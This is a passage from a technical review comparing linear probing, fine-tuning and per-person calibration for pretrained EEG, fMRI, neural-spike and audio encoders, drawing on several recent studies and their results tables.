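Chen and colleagues also pretrained one architecture, REVE-base, on six amounts of EEG, from 600 to 30,000 hours, with the same objective and optimiser each time. Between the smallest and largest amounts, the average fine-tuned score rose by 6.69 points in within-subject tests and by 4.22 points in cross-subject tests. Since only the pretraining data changed, these gains came from the additional data.

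To see how fine-tuning produced the higher scores, they measured how far it moved the weights:

‖*θ*_after − *θ*_before‖ / ‖*θ*_before‖

where *θ* is the list of all the weights and ‖·‖ is its length as a vector. They also used centred kernel alignment to measure how much the network's outputs changed. With more pretraining data, the weights moved less and the outputs changed more. With little pretraining data, the changes were concentrated in the last layers. From 15,000 hours upwards they extended to the middle layers, while the early layers stayed much the same.

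These measurements do not suit the idea that a well-pretrained encoder already outputs what the task needs. The best fine-tuned networks had moved furthest from the outputs that a linear probe on the final layer would have tested. More pretraining seems to lead to weights from which a short move reaches a good solution. (The result for the weights is less certain than the one for the outputs. The formula divides by the length of the pretrained weights, so the ratio would also fall if longer pretraining simply made the weights larger.)

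It would help to know whether linear probe scores grew at the same rate as fine-tuning scores. Chen and colleagues probed all six encoders and plotted the scores, but they state a gain only for full fine-tuning. The steady improvement they found with more data therefore applies to fine-tuned networks and does not show whether the frozen representation improved equally.

### Gains for individual models and tasks

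An average over ten models and many tasks can hide cases where pretraining does nothing. In October 2026, Jeon, Cho and Suh examined such cases in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. They tested LaBraM, CBraMod, EEGPT, LUNA, LuMamba and a model of their own, using three controls that most reports on these models lack. They ran an untrained copy of every encoder, fitted the same linear classifier to band power (the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges at each electrode), and used validation data to choose which layer to probe.

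The full fine-tuning experiments used five benchmarks and five random seeds. The pretrained network beat its untrained copy on average in 23 of the 30 pairs of model and dataset. Only five gains and one loss met the paper's criterion for a clear difference, which is a mean difference more than twice its standard deviation across seeds.

Two of the five clear gains are for the researchers' own model. Two more, for CBraMod and LaBraM, are on TUAB, a dataset from the hospital that also supplied pretraining data for both models. The only clear gain for a public model on data from elsewhere is CBraMod's 23.7 points on Lee2019, in which people imagined moving their left or right hand.

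The threshold is strict. With five seeds, a mean of twice the standard deviation corresponds to a *t* statistic of 4, while an ordinary 95% interval requires only 2.8. By that standard there were seven gains and two losses. Many of the other pairs may have real gains that would take more than five seeds to establish. A single seed is even less reliable. For LaBraM on TUSL, a set of hospital recordings, one seed gave a loss of 6.0 points, but the average of five seeds was a gain of 5.9.

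Three pairs show how much *F* − *P* and *F* − *S* can differ. Scores are AUROC in per cent, and the probe column uses the layer that scored best on the test data, which inflates the probe's scores.

| Model and task | Probe (*P*) | Fine-tuned (*F*) | Scratch (*S*) | *F* − *P* | *F* − *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, imagined movement (Lee2019) | 54.5 | 84.8 | 61.1 | +30.3 | +23.7 |
| LaBraM, abnormal recordings (TUAB) | 85.0 | 87.4 | 81.3 | +2.4 | +6.1 |
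| LUNA, Alzheimer's disease (APAVA) | 99.1 | 66.3 | 93.5 | −32.8 | −27.2 |

For CBraMod, pretraining accounts for more than three quarters of a very large probing gap, so this probe did understate the encoder's value to someone who can fine-tune it. These probes averaged all the tokens, which Fu and colleagues found reduces CBraMod to chance on a similar task. A better readout might therefore have closed much of the gap, but the 23.7 points do not depend on the probe's design.

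LaBraM has a small probing gap and a larger gain from pretraining. A linear classifier on its frozen encoder beats the whole network trained from scratch, so the probe captures most of what pretraining contributed.

LUNA performed much worse when fine-tuning started from pretrained weights. Jeon and colleagues repeated the comparison at three learning rates, using the same rate for both networks each time, and the drop remained, ranging from 12.4 to 28.7 points. The APAVA test set has only four people, so the result may not apply to other patients, but it shows that a fine-tuned score is not always an upper limit on what an encoder offers.

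### Untrained encoders and band power

The same controls apply to frozen encoders. The table compares two of the models on four more tasks, with the layer chosen on validation data. The scores, all in per cent, are AUROC for P300 (a brain response to a rare stimulus), balanced accuracy for sleep, macro-F1 for emotion and accuracy for imagined movement. Macro-F1 is an average over classes that penalises both missed and false detections.

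| Input to the linear classifier | P300 | Five sleep stages | Eight emotions | Four imagined movements, within subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, pretrained | 76.8 | 59.6 | 16.5 | 34.4 |
| CBraMod, untrained | 70.3 | 46.1 | 13.9 | 28.8 |
| EEGPT, pretrained | 58.8 | 55.2 | 15.1 | 27.8 |
| EEGPT, untrained | 64.1 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 37.9 |
| Band power | 58.9–59.4 | 51.1–52.0 | 17.7–19.0 | 51.4–51.6 |

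On every task, pretraining improved CBraMod's features and worsened EEGPT's. An untrained copy of the encoder did at least as well as the pretrained one for three of six models on sleep, three of six on emotion, two of five on imagined movement and one of six on P300. Many of these differences are too small to trust, because two random initialisations of the same network differed by 3.0 points on average.

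Band power beat every frozen encoder on emotion and imagined movement. The margin on imagined movement was large, and EEGNet trained from scratch did even better than band power, at 55.2%. So the recordings contained usable signal, but a linear classifier could recover little of it from the frozen, averaged features. On P300, a brief voltage change rather than a rhythm, most of the encoders beat band power.

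Choosing a layer by its test score can distort these comparisons. If several layers are equally good, random error will make one of them look best on the test data, and reporting that layer's score overstates its performance. Jeon and colleagues found that choosing on test data raised the score by 3.4 points on average and by 19.1 points in the worst case. In 9 of 36 cases, an inner layer appeared to beat the final one only because it was chosen this way. This error inflates the probe's score and so shrinks the probing gap, whereas most of the faults described earlier widen it.

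### Representation quality and trainability

Jeon and colleagues distinguish two things that pretraining can improve. Representation quality is *P* − *R*, where *R* is the linear probe score of the untrained encoder. Trainability is *F* − *S*.

Representation quality and trainability can differ greatly. CBraMod on Lee2019 has a representation quality of 3.1 points and a trainability of 23.7. LUNA on APAVA has a small positive representation quality, though its size depends on which layer is selected in validation, and a trainability of about −27 points.

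Jeon and colleagues sorted the 30 pairs by the signs of representation quality and trainability, ignoring differences of one point or less. Both were positive in 14 pairs, only representation quality in three, and only trainability in one. In the other 12, at least one difference was too small to count. The two quantities therefore seldom had opposite signs. Probing rarely showed no benefit from pretraining when fine-tuning showed one, but it could miss the size of the benefit.

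High trainability therefore doesn't prove that the frozen representation held information the linear probe missed. To look for such information directly, Jeon and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and tried more flexible readouts. On the final layer, a probe with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by more than three points in at most 1 of 18 cases. A learned weighting of the tokens did worse than plain averaging in all six cases tested. They conclude that neither linearity nor averaging explains the low scores. Their evidence about linearity is fairly strong for averaged features, but their evidence about averaging is weaker because the learned weighting still merged all the electrodes into one vector, as did the least successful learned weighting in Fu and colleagues' tests.

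### Controls on clinical recordings

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) applied similar controls to hospital data, mostly with frozen encoders, and set four conditions for crediting an advantage to pretraining. First, the encoder must beat the stronger of two sets of hand-designed features. Second, the margin must be statistically distinguishable from zero where the data allow a test. Third, the pretraining data must not overlap with the test cohort or come from a closely related source. Fourth, the encoder must beat an untrained copy of itself, and its probe must beat the same probe trained on shuffled labels. None of the six tasks met all four conditions.

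The pretrained REVE encoder scored higher than untrained copies on seizure detection in CHB-MIT (79.3 against an average of 69.1) but lower on CAUEEG (57.0 against 66.7), a Korean dataset in which the task is to tell normal recordings from mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Simple hand-designed features scored about 73 on CAUEEG, more than any of the five encoders tested.

Seizure detection came closest to meeting the conditions. REVE beat the strongest hand-designed baseline by 5.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 11.2. With 23 patients, the test could easily miss a real advantage, so failing the conditions does not prove that pretraining was useless. Zare also formulated the conditions after running the analyses. Results on this dataset, CHB-MIT, warrant further caution because an untrained copy of BIOT beat the fine-tuned model in the re-examination described earlier.

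A further control tests whether adaptation depends on correct labels. Zare adapted REVE with LoRA on Western recordings, once with correct labels and once with scrambled ones, and then probed it on the Korean data. In the two-class version, the scores were 83.97 and 83.92, respectively. If that result held up, adaptation could improve an encoder without teaching it anything about the diagnosis, and the improvement would not be hidden value from pretraining either. But the two runs differed in training length and seed, so the similar scores are only suggestive.

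### Why the two EEG evaluations disagree

EEG-Arena found that pretraining helped all ten models with enough labels, while the controlled evaluation found few clear gains. They disagree partly because they count gains differently. Chen and colleagues average over many tasks, which can reveal a modest benefit that no single task would establish. Jeon and colleagues judge each pair separately against its own variation between seeds. Averaging their 30 gains instead gives about 3.3 points in favour of pretraining. This is smaller than EEG-Arena's 8.2 points but has the same sign, although most of the scores are AUROC and so are on a different scale from EEG-Arena's.

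The models also differ. EEG-Arena includes REVE-base and HEAR-large, which the controlled evaluation does not. The controlled evaluation includes its authors' own model, whose first-stage filters removed nearly all activity above one cycle per second because of a programming error.

The amount of labeled data may explain some of the rest, since the gain in EEG-Arena depends strongly on it. The training sets in the controlled evaluation range from 347 five-second windows for APAVA to 12,866 for TUAB, but the average gain does not rise steadily with the number of windows. It is largest on Lee2019, which has 2,080 windows, and only 1.5 points on TUAB. This is weak evidence against an effect of labels, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

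Tuning could have led Jeon and colleagues to underestimate the gains from pretraining and Chen and colleagues to overestimate them. Jeon and colleagues gave untrained networks a learning rate ten times higher than pretrained ones, because they expected a shared rate to leave the untrained networks undertrained. They also used five-second windows throughout, although CBraMod was pretrained on 30-second ones. Adjusting the learning rate for each pretrained model would have raised its score by 3.1 points on average, so their main figures probably underestimate what the pretrained models can do. Chen and colleagues kept each model's own preprocessing, which favours the pretrained networks because it matches their pretraining conditions. They describe the pretrained and untrained networks as matched in architecture and data. If both also shared a learning rate suited to fine-tuning, some of the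 8.2 points would reflect poor training from scratch. Tuning both networks equally thoroughly at every label budget would separate these explanations.

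## When each person needs a separate calibration

An encoder's features can separate the classes well within each person and still score badly in a cross-subject test, which uses one decision boundary for everyone. Calibrating on a few trials from each new user may therefore get much more from the same frozen encoder than the probe score suggests.

### Two small examples

Suppose an encoder outputs one number per trial, and rest and movement trials are equally common. For person A, the output is −6 at rest and −4 during movement. For person B, it is 4 at rest and 6 during movement. Movement raises the output by 2 in both people, but B's values are 10 higher than A's. A threshold of 5 classifies all of B's trials correctly but labels all of A's as rest, which gives 75% accuracy overall, and no other single threshold does better.

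Subtracting each person's own average turns the values into −1 and +1 for both people, and a threshold of 0 then gives 100% accuracy. This centring requires recordings from the new person but no labels. However, it depends on the mix of classes. If nine tenths of A's trials are rest, A's average is −5.8 and the centred values are −0.2 and 1.8, so a little noise will push rest trials over the threshold. If all of A's trials are rest, centring moves them to 0 and removes the information that identified them as rest.

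In the second example, A's rest and movement trials give −1 and +1, and B's give +1 and −1. A shared threshold gets 50%. Centring each person's values doesn't help, since both averages are already 0. Suppose the probe also receives an input *p*, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. The trials then lie at the four corners of a square, with each class on opposite corners. A straight line can put at most three corners on the correct side, so a linear probe gets at most 75% even with this input. The product *pz* of identity and feature separates the classes, because it is positive for movement and negative for rest in both people. A separate linear probe for each person also gets 100%.

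Both examples fit one formula. The score for person *p* is

*w*ₚ · *z* + *b*ₚ

where *z* is the feature vector. In the first example people need different offsets *b*ₚ, and in the second they need different weights *w*ₚ. Taken over the whole group, different weights amount to a nonlinear interaction between identity and features. Within each person, the best rule is still linear. A flexible classifier that beats a shared linear probe may therefore be exploiting differences between people, in which case a linear probe for each person would often be enough.

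A flexible classifier still needs calibration, though. It cannot determine which direction applies to a new person C unless something else in the recording indicates it. A few labels from C can identify the direction. If a single labelled trial points the right way 70% of the time, a majority vote over five is right 84% of the time.

### How much of a representation is identity

Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, measured how strongly the features of LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE depend on whose brain produced the recording. For any grouping of the recording windows, by person or by label, they computed the share of the variance that lies between the groups:

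Σ_c *n*_c ‖*m*_c − *m*‖² / Σᵢ ‖*z*ᵢ − *m*‖²

where *z*ᵢ is the feature vector of window *i*, *m* is the overall average, and *m*_c is the average of the *n*_c windows in group *c*.

In two of the four datasets, EEGMAT (rest or mental arithmetic) and SleepDep (rested or after 24 hours without sleep), everyone contributed both classes. In ADFTD (Alzheimer's disease or healthy), each person has one label, as do 14 of the 17 people in Stress, whose labels come from a questionnaire. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy over the three models, in per cent, on people outside the training set. Guessing gives 50.

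| Dataset | People | Identity's share | Label's share | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT | 36 | 27–30 | 1.1–1.8 | 70.8–75.5 | 69.4–72.7 |
| SleepDep | 36 | 31–39 | 0.5–2.2 | 54.2–55.6 | 48.1–54.6 |
| ADFTD | 65 | 46–59 | 4.6–6.6 | 75.1–81.4 | 76.9–79.6 |
| Stress | 17 | 18–21 | 1.4–2.9 | 44.0–49.7 | 42.9–49.1 |

With random features, identity's share would be between 0.3% and 2.1%. That comparison treats the five-second windows as independent, although windows from one recording resemble each other for many reasons. "Identity" also includes the electrode placement and the person's state that day. In ADFTD, where everyone has a single recording, these effects cannot be separated from the person.

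Part of the identity signal comes from the smooth background of the EEG spectrum. The spectrum consists of this background, which falls as frequency rises, plus peaks at particular rhythms. When Lin and colleagues removed the background from the recordings, a linear probe trained to recognise the person lost 9 to 19 points with LaBraM and CBraMod, but almost nothing with REVE.

Features can be useful even when their identity share is large. In the first numerical example, identity accounts for 96% of the variance and the label for 4%, yet centring gives a perfect score. In the second example, both shares are zero, yet every person needs a separate probe. The measure reflects differences between people's averages, which may be easy to correct, but not differences in the direction that separates each person's classes.

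### Erasing identity

Lin and colleagues next removed the directions in which people's averages differ, using least-squares concept erasure. This method changes the features as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can tell the people apart. With 36 people, it removes 35 of the 200 directions that LaBraM or CBraMod provides.

On EEGMAT, the erasure raised the linear probe's score by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 7.4 for REVE and 6.0 for CBraMod. LaBraM reached 87.5%, compared with 84.7% for logistic regression on hand-designed spectral features. Before erasure, the regression had scored higher than every encoder, frozen or fine-tuned. On SleepDep, where the probes were close to chance, the gains were 0.9 to 7.4 points.

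The researchers repeated the test on five more datasets. For three of them, earlier research had established a brain response that people share. Gains on those three ranged from 4 to 27 points, with the largest on imagined movement. On the two without such a response, the changes ranged from −18 to +5 points.

Erasure is a linear step, so these gains do not come from overcoming a limit of linear classifiers. The ordinary probe could have found the same solution but did not, probably because the roughly 29 people in each training set were too few to show which directions to ignore. The test people's own recordings may also have helped, since the number of erased directions suggests that Lin and colleagues used everyone's data to find them. Each person in EEGMAT has one recording of each class, so making everyone's average the same tends to put a person's two recordings on opposite sides of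 the boundary. A real user would have to supply unlabelled recordings of both conditions to get the same benefit.

Erasure is not meaningful for ADFTD because each patient has a single label, so removing the differences between people's averages also removes the difference between the sick and the healthy. Personal calibration is impossible for both ADFTD and TUAB.

### Whether people share a direction

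Lin and colleagues tested whether the difference between classes points in the same direction for different people, as in the first numerical example, or in opposite directions, as in the second. For each person, they subtracted the average features of one class from those of the other, then took the cosine of the angle between these differences for every pair of people. The cosine is +1 in the first example and −1 in the second. On EEGMAT it averaged between 0.07 and 0.15, depending on the model, and on SleepDep it was about 0.

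A probe trained on many people can still find a shared direction despite such low values. Suppose each person's difference is the sum of a common vector and an individual one pointing in a random direction. An average cosine of 0.15 then means that the common vector makes up 15% of the squared length. Averaging over 36 people leaves the common vector intact and divides the squared length of the individual part by 36, so the common vector makes up 86% of the squared length of the average.

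The individual part may be a stable personal pattern that a personal probe could use, or it may be noise and drift. Lin and colleagues suggest that SleepDep's features could support accurate calibration within a person but transfer poorly to others. Testing this would take more recordings. Each person was rested on one occasion and sleep-deprived on another, so a personal probe might learn to recognise the occasion instead of the effect of sleep loss.

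After fine-tuning on the whole group, the share of feature variance explained by a person's identity rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 10 to 63 points. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the six combinations with an established shared response, and changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points in the other six. The rise in identity's share may be partly artificial. For a related test, the researchers pooled test features from five separately fine-tuned networks. If they did so here, differences between networks would count as differences between people.

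Fine-tuning also rarely improved the scores. Lin and colleagues write that it came within one point of the linear probe in 10 of 12 combinations, but their table shows only three that close. Fine-tuning scored more than a point higher in two and more than a point lower in seven, and on average it scored 1.5 points lower. Lin and colleagues used each model's published settings without tuning them for these small datasets, so better settings might have raised the fine-tuning scores.

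### What personal adapters add in EEG

To measure the value of calibration, an evaluator has to compare the same model with and without it. Tao and Chen (2026), in *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?*, made this comparison for imagined left- and right-hand movements. They kept each pretrained encoder frozen and trained a shared adapter and classifier on many people. They then froze the adapter and classifier too, and fitted a second, personal set of LoRA matrices to each new user's labelled trials. For LaBraM, the personal set has 153,600 weights.

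As an unusual control, their study also gave each user other people's adapters. If a stranger's adapter helps as much as the user's own, the gain comes from extra training, not from information about the user.

In 235 people, calibrating the model to each person on the first half of a session raised balanced accuracy on the second half by 1.5 to 5.4 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gains were about 1.6 points on PhysioNet-MI, which had 22 calibration trials per person, and 3.4 to 5.4 points on two datasets with 80 to 120 trials per person. Training the shared model for up to four times as long did not remove these gains.

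Real users come back on another day, so the table shows balanced accuracy on the second day for 54 people from Lee2019, who provided 100 calibration trials each day.

| Model | Shared model only | Other people's first-day adapters | Own first-day adapter | Own second-day adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 70.0 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| REVE | 78.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| LaBraM | 76.4 | 75.3 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

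The first-day adapter kept 61% of the benefit of recalibrating on the second day for REVE and 83% for LaBraM, but almost none for CBraMod. With CBraMod, a person's own first-day adapter still beat other people's by 2.9 points, but only because other people's adapters made the shared model worse, so that comparison alone would have made the first-day adapter look useful when it wasn't.

Updating the first-day adapter with 5, 10 or 20 labels from the second day mostly did not help, and it lowered LaBraM's accuracy by 0.9 to 2.0 points. The first few trials of a session may all belong to one class, which would make them unrepresentative of the session.

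The gains are modest, and other people's labels often helped more than the user's own. Tao and Chen trained a classical decoder, a linear classifier on features of the signal's covariance, separately for each person. With 100 trials from the same day, it scored 70.9% on Lee2019, well below the shared REVE and LaBraM models. On Cho2017, it scored 66.4%, above the shared versions of LaBraM (60.7%) and CBraMod (64.2%). Pretraining on Lee2019 may have raised REVE's scores there, but LaBraM was not pretrained on that dataset.

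The personal adapters were inside the encoder and the classifier stayed fixed, so the results do not show whether a personal linear probe would have helped as much. They do suggest that simple offsets were not the main problem, at least for CBraMod. Tao and Chen also tried Euclidean alignment, which uses unlabelled data to even out the variances and correlations of each person's channels, but it did not reliably help.

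### A shared fMRI probe that needed little calibration

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygenation. In *State of Mind*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to study people watching films. Their model, Spectator, condenses the last three minutes of a person's fMRI into a set of features and predicts how these will change over the next minute, given the film. A linear probe then converts the predicted features into activity in 1,000 regions of the cortex.

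The researchers trained one probe on 148 people and tested it on others whom neither the model nor the probe had seen. They then added a personal correction to the probe,

prediction = *Wz* + *R*ₚ*z*

where *W* is the shared probe and *R*ₚ is fitted to the new person's first few minutes, with a penalty on large entries. The scores are the percentage of variance explained. "Updating" means that the model also receives a few new scans during the minute it is predicting.

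| Minutes of personal data | Forecast | Forecast with updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.28 | 16.70 |
| 1 | 7.29 | 16.71 |
| 5 | 7.40 | 16.85 |
| 15 | 7.67 | 17.13 |

Fifteen minutes of calibration added only 0.39 and 0.43 points. Both gains are statistically clear, and they grew roughly in proportion to recording time between 5 and 15 minutes, so longer calibration might add more. Wei and colleagues conclude that the shared probe already captures nearly all the predictable signal. Performance was flat at first, but this shows only that a few minutes of calibration add little, since a heavily penalised correction stays close to zero with so little data.

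A shared probe was more likely to work in this experiment than in EEG, for two reasons. Everyone's data were already on the same map of 1,000 regions, so region 500 means roughly the same place in every brain. The model also receives the person's own fMRI as input and predicts more of the same signal. In tests on a second dataset of four people, giving the model somebody else's fMRI from the same moment of the film cut the forecast score from 16.0% to 6.7%. Leaving out the fMRI altogether gave 9.4%. Individual differences mattered a great deal, but the model could account for them using the input, without changing its weights. Predicting a label such as left or right hand is different, because the input doesn't show how the label relates to the activity.

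### Personal input layers for fMRI

When people's signals have no common coordinates, calibration has to begin at the input. For example, decoders that use fMRI to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at take in signals from thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, whose number and arrangement differ from person to person.

In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) gave each person a linear layer that maps 13,000 to 18,000 voxels to 4,096 shared features, and used the same model for everyone after that layer. They pretrained the system on seven people with 30 to 40 hours of scanning each, then fine-tuned it on one hour from an eighth person. They report that the reconstructions were about as good as those from a model trained on 40 times as much data from that person alone.

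A personal linear layer of this kind could solve both numerical examples, by adding 5 to A's values and subtracting 5 from B's in the first, and by reversing the sign of B's values in the second. But the layer has 53 to 74 million weights fitted to 750 viewings of images, so it relies on a penalty to prevent overfitting. MindEye2 also fine-tuned the shared network, so its success doesn't show that the linear layer alone was enough.

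One hour of data from each new person is still a common amount. *Duala* (2026), which builds on MindEye2, defines its task as adapting to a new person with about an hour of data, or 2.5% of the full dataset. *StableMind* (2026) warns that adapting directly to a new person with limited data tends to cause overfitting. Smaller amounts can still be useful for the reverse task of predicting fMRI from pictures. *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* (2025) adapted a pretrained model with about 4, 40 or 160 minutes of scanning, and in all three cases the adapted model beat one trained from scratch on the same data.

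Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MindAdapter*, dispute that a linear map between people is sufficient. They freeze a pretrained linear map *F* from one person's voxels to another's and add a small nonlinear correction *A*:

*x* → *F*(*x*) + *A*(*F*(*x*))

They fit *A* with a few pictures that both people have seen, along with other data from the first person. They argue that the linear map leaves systematic errors, and that the image decoder magnifies some errors far more than others. The second point concerns the training target, since any map trained to match voxels, linear or not, can end up most accurate on voxels that matter less to the decoder. The method improved image reconstruction and retrieval, but it changed both the form of the map and the training objective, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that people differ nonlinearly.

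### New neurons in implanted recordings

Electrodes implanted in the brain record individual neurons, and no neuron in one animal corresponds exactly to a neuron in another. *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023) introduced a widely used solution in a model called POYO. Each neuron has an embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers that determines how the network processes that neuron's signals. For a new recording, the researchers freeze the network and learn only new embeddings, one for each neuron and one for the session, which comes to 12,928 numbers for a recording of 100 neurons.

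In *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models* (2025), Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues compared this method with full fine-tuning in POSSM, a faster successor to POYO. The new embeddings typically make up less than 1% of POSSM's weights. The model predicted the speed and direction of a monkey's hand, and the scores below are *R*² for one version of it.

| Test recordings | From scratch | New embeddings only | Full fine-tuning |
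|---|---|---|---|
| Known monkey, new days (2016) | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| Known monkey, new days (2010) | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.815 |
| New monkey, reaching from the centre | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.902 |
| New monkey, random targets | 0.769 | 0.752 | 0.772 |
| New monkey, new dataset | 0.816 | 0.794 | 0.865 |

Learning only the embeddings beat training from scratch in one row out of five, while full fine-tuning beat it in all five. The difference between learning only the embeddings and full fine-tuning was negligible for the known monkey's 2016 recordings and largest, at 0.07, for a new monkey from a new dataset, though that result comes from a single session. A test that kept the network frozen would have suggested that pretraining was worth little for new animals, clearly understating its value. POYO showed the same pattern on its new monkey, where new embeddings alone scored 0.901, training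 from scratch 0.919 and fine-tuning 0.938.

The embeddings pass through the whole nonlinear network, so this is not a linear probe. The results show that even a flexible input calibration can miss some of the benefit of pretraining when the rest of the network stays fixed.

Recent papers keep the same division but differ in what they retrain. For a new day, *NeuroLens* (2026) trains new embeddings and a new decoder head for a POYO-style model and freezes the rest. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on 126 mice and fine-tuned them on 13 others, using the first 40% of the trials in each session, or roughly half an hour, as calibration data. The pretrained models did better than models trained on a single session, but the gain depended strongly on how well the pretraining task matched the final one.

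### Leakage between calibration and test data

Tests of calibration are easy to get wrong because the same person must appear in both the training and the test data. This overlap is legitimate only when the user will supply calibration data in practice.

The Stress dataset shows how large the error can be. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that reported a balanced accuracy of 90% with the same people in the training and test sets. When they used different people for training and testing, the three encoders scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing. A probe on REVE's features identified the person a recording came from 98% of the time. Since most people in the dataset have only one label, a classifier that recognises someone from the training set can give the right label without detecting stress.

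Separating people doesn't remove every problem of this kind. A model may still rely on a trait, such as age, that happens to correlate with the diagnosis in a small group. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording each person in both conditions when the condition can change, and checking the features against independent physiological evidence when it can't.

Leakage can also occur within a single person's data. Neighbouring windows share slow drifts, electrode contact and the person's mood, so a model tested on a random split of one recording can score well by recognising when a window was recorded. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) found that labelled eight-second examples from the same person helped a model identify what that person was doing. The calibration and test windows did not overlap, but they came from the same task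 recording, and the paper acknowledges that the model may have used features of the recording.

Splitting calibration and test data by time is safer. Andre and colleagues calibrate on the start of each session and test on the end, which also exposes the model to changes over the session. Scotti and colleagues calibrate on a person's first scanning session and test on later ones. Testing on a separate day is stricter still, and the benefit of CBraMod's personal adapters was gone by the next day.

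Evaluators should also choose the calibration settings using data from other people. Tao and Chen selected the learning rate and number of steps on validation subjects and applied them unchanged to every new user. Choosing these settings by each user's test score would inflate the result, as choosing layers that way does. With only 22 or 23 test trials per person, as on PhysioNet-MI, one extra correct answer raises a person's score by more than four points.

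## Speech, audio, heart and wearable signals

Linear probes can also fall well short of fine-tuning on signals from outside the brain, but they do not always. With sound recordings, a linear probe can miss most of what fine-tuning gets from an encoder, and a better readout of the same frozen encoder recovers much of the difference. With heart and motion recordings, the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning depends strongly on the model and the task, and a linear probe sometimes does as well as fine-tuning.

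### Bird calls

Some of the largest gaps appear in bird-sound classification. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) presents Bird-MAE, a masked autoencoder trained on 1.7 million clips of bird sounds. The encoder receives each five-second clip as a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, cut into 8 × 32 = 256 patches. In the main test, the classifier identifies which of 21 species are calling, possibly several at once, in a clip from the Sierra Nevada. The score is mean average precision, which is high when clips that contain a species rank above those that don't. The table gives this score in per cent for Bird-MAE and, for comparison, Audio-MAE, a similar model pretrained on general sounds.

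| Encoder | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Attentive probe | Prototype probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-MAE, ViT-B | 9.35 | 10.45 | 31.43 | 20.89 | 43.11 |
| Bird-MAE, ViT-B | 13.06 | 17.23 | 43.12 | 43.84 | 52.06 |
| Bird-MAE, ViT-L | 13.29 | 15.22 | 47.81 | 49.97 | 55.28 |
| Bird-MAE, ViT-H | 13.83 | 18.71 | 45.73 | 47.52 | 54.05 |

The probes in the first two columns of scores work on the average of all the tokens. Adding a hidden layer to that average gains only 1 to 5 points, while an attentive probe gains 22 to 35. The prototype probe is the researchers' own design. It learns 20 vectors for each species and compares each vector *p* with every token *h*ᵢ, keeping only the best match:

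*s* = maxᵢ (*p* · *h*ᵢ) / (‖*p*‖ ‖*h*ᵢ‖)

The probe scores each species by a weighted sum of its 20 best matches, with no negative weights. On the ViT-L encoder, it closes 87% of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning, and it has 430,000 parameters, about a fifth as many as the attentive probe.

Averaging is so harmful here because it dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. Suppose a call adds 1 to one feature in 4 of the 256 tokens, and the feature otherwise varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average rises by 4/256, or about 0.016, which is hardly more than its own standard deviation of 0.2/√256 = 0.0125. The maximum rises from about 0.56 to about 1.2, which is easy to detect.

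The readout matters much less after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned ViT-L encoder scored 53.15 with plain averaging and 55.28 with prototypes, a difference of about 2 points, compared with 37 points when the encoder was frozen. Presumably the encoder learns from the labels to spread the evidence of a call over many tokens, so averaging no longer hides it.

Rauch and colleagues also used the Sierra Nevada recordings to develop their method, but the result holds on average over all eight of their bird datasets. The ViT-L encoder averages 14.3 with a linear probe, 42.3 with prototypes and 45.4 after fine-tuning. The training clips come from microphones pointed at a bird and the test clips from microphones that record in all directions, a shift that can make fine-tuning do worse than a frozen probe. Here fine-tuning still beat prototypes by three points, perhaps because the researchers mixed background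 noise and overlapping calls into the training clips.

### Everyday sounds

*Unmute the Patch Tokens* (Rauch, Heinrich, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on six audio encoders and 13 datasets. Its linear probe uses the class token instead of an average. For five of the encoders, it also lists fine-tuned scores from the papers that introduced them. Each cell below gives the linear, attentive, prototype and fine-tuned scores, in that order. The AudioSet scores are mean average precision, and the others are accuracy.

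| Encoder | AudioSet (several sounds per clip) | ESC-50 (one sound per clip) | Speech Commands (one word per clip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-MAE | 8.4 / 17.1 / 22.3 / 37.1 | 22.1 / 86.3 / 83.7 / 94.1 | 12.4 / 84.9 / 79.5 / 98.3 |
| ASiT | 18.4 / 18.7 / 21.0 / 38.6 | 76.1 / 78.3 / 80.3 / 95.3 | 62.2 / 86.3 / 89.5 / 98.9 |
| BEATs | 24.7 / 21.9 / 31.5 / 38.9 | 78.9 / 83.2 / 84.1 / 95.6 | 87.0 / 95.0 / 96.5 / 98.3 |
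| EAT | 17.3 / 26.1 / 31.7 / 40.2 | 75.3 / 89.8 / 86.8 / 95.9 | 69.1 / 93.2 / 90.4 / 98.3 |
| SSLAM | 17.0 / 24.4 / 30.9 / 40.9 | 74.2 / 89.0 / 84.7 / 96.2 | 64.8 / 93.8 / 91.9 / 98.1 |

On AudioSet, the prototype probe closes between 13% (ASiT) and 63% (EAT) of the gap, much less than for birds. Some of the remaining gap may come from the training data rather than the encoder. The probes trained on stored features, so they received the same audio on every pass, whereas fine-tuning recipes usually vary it.

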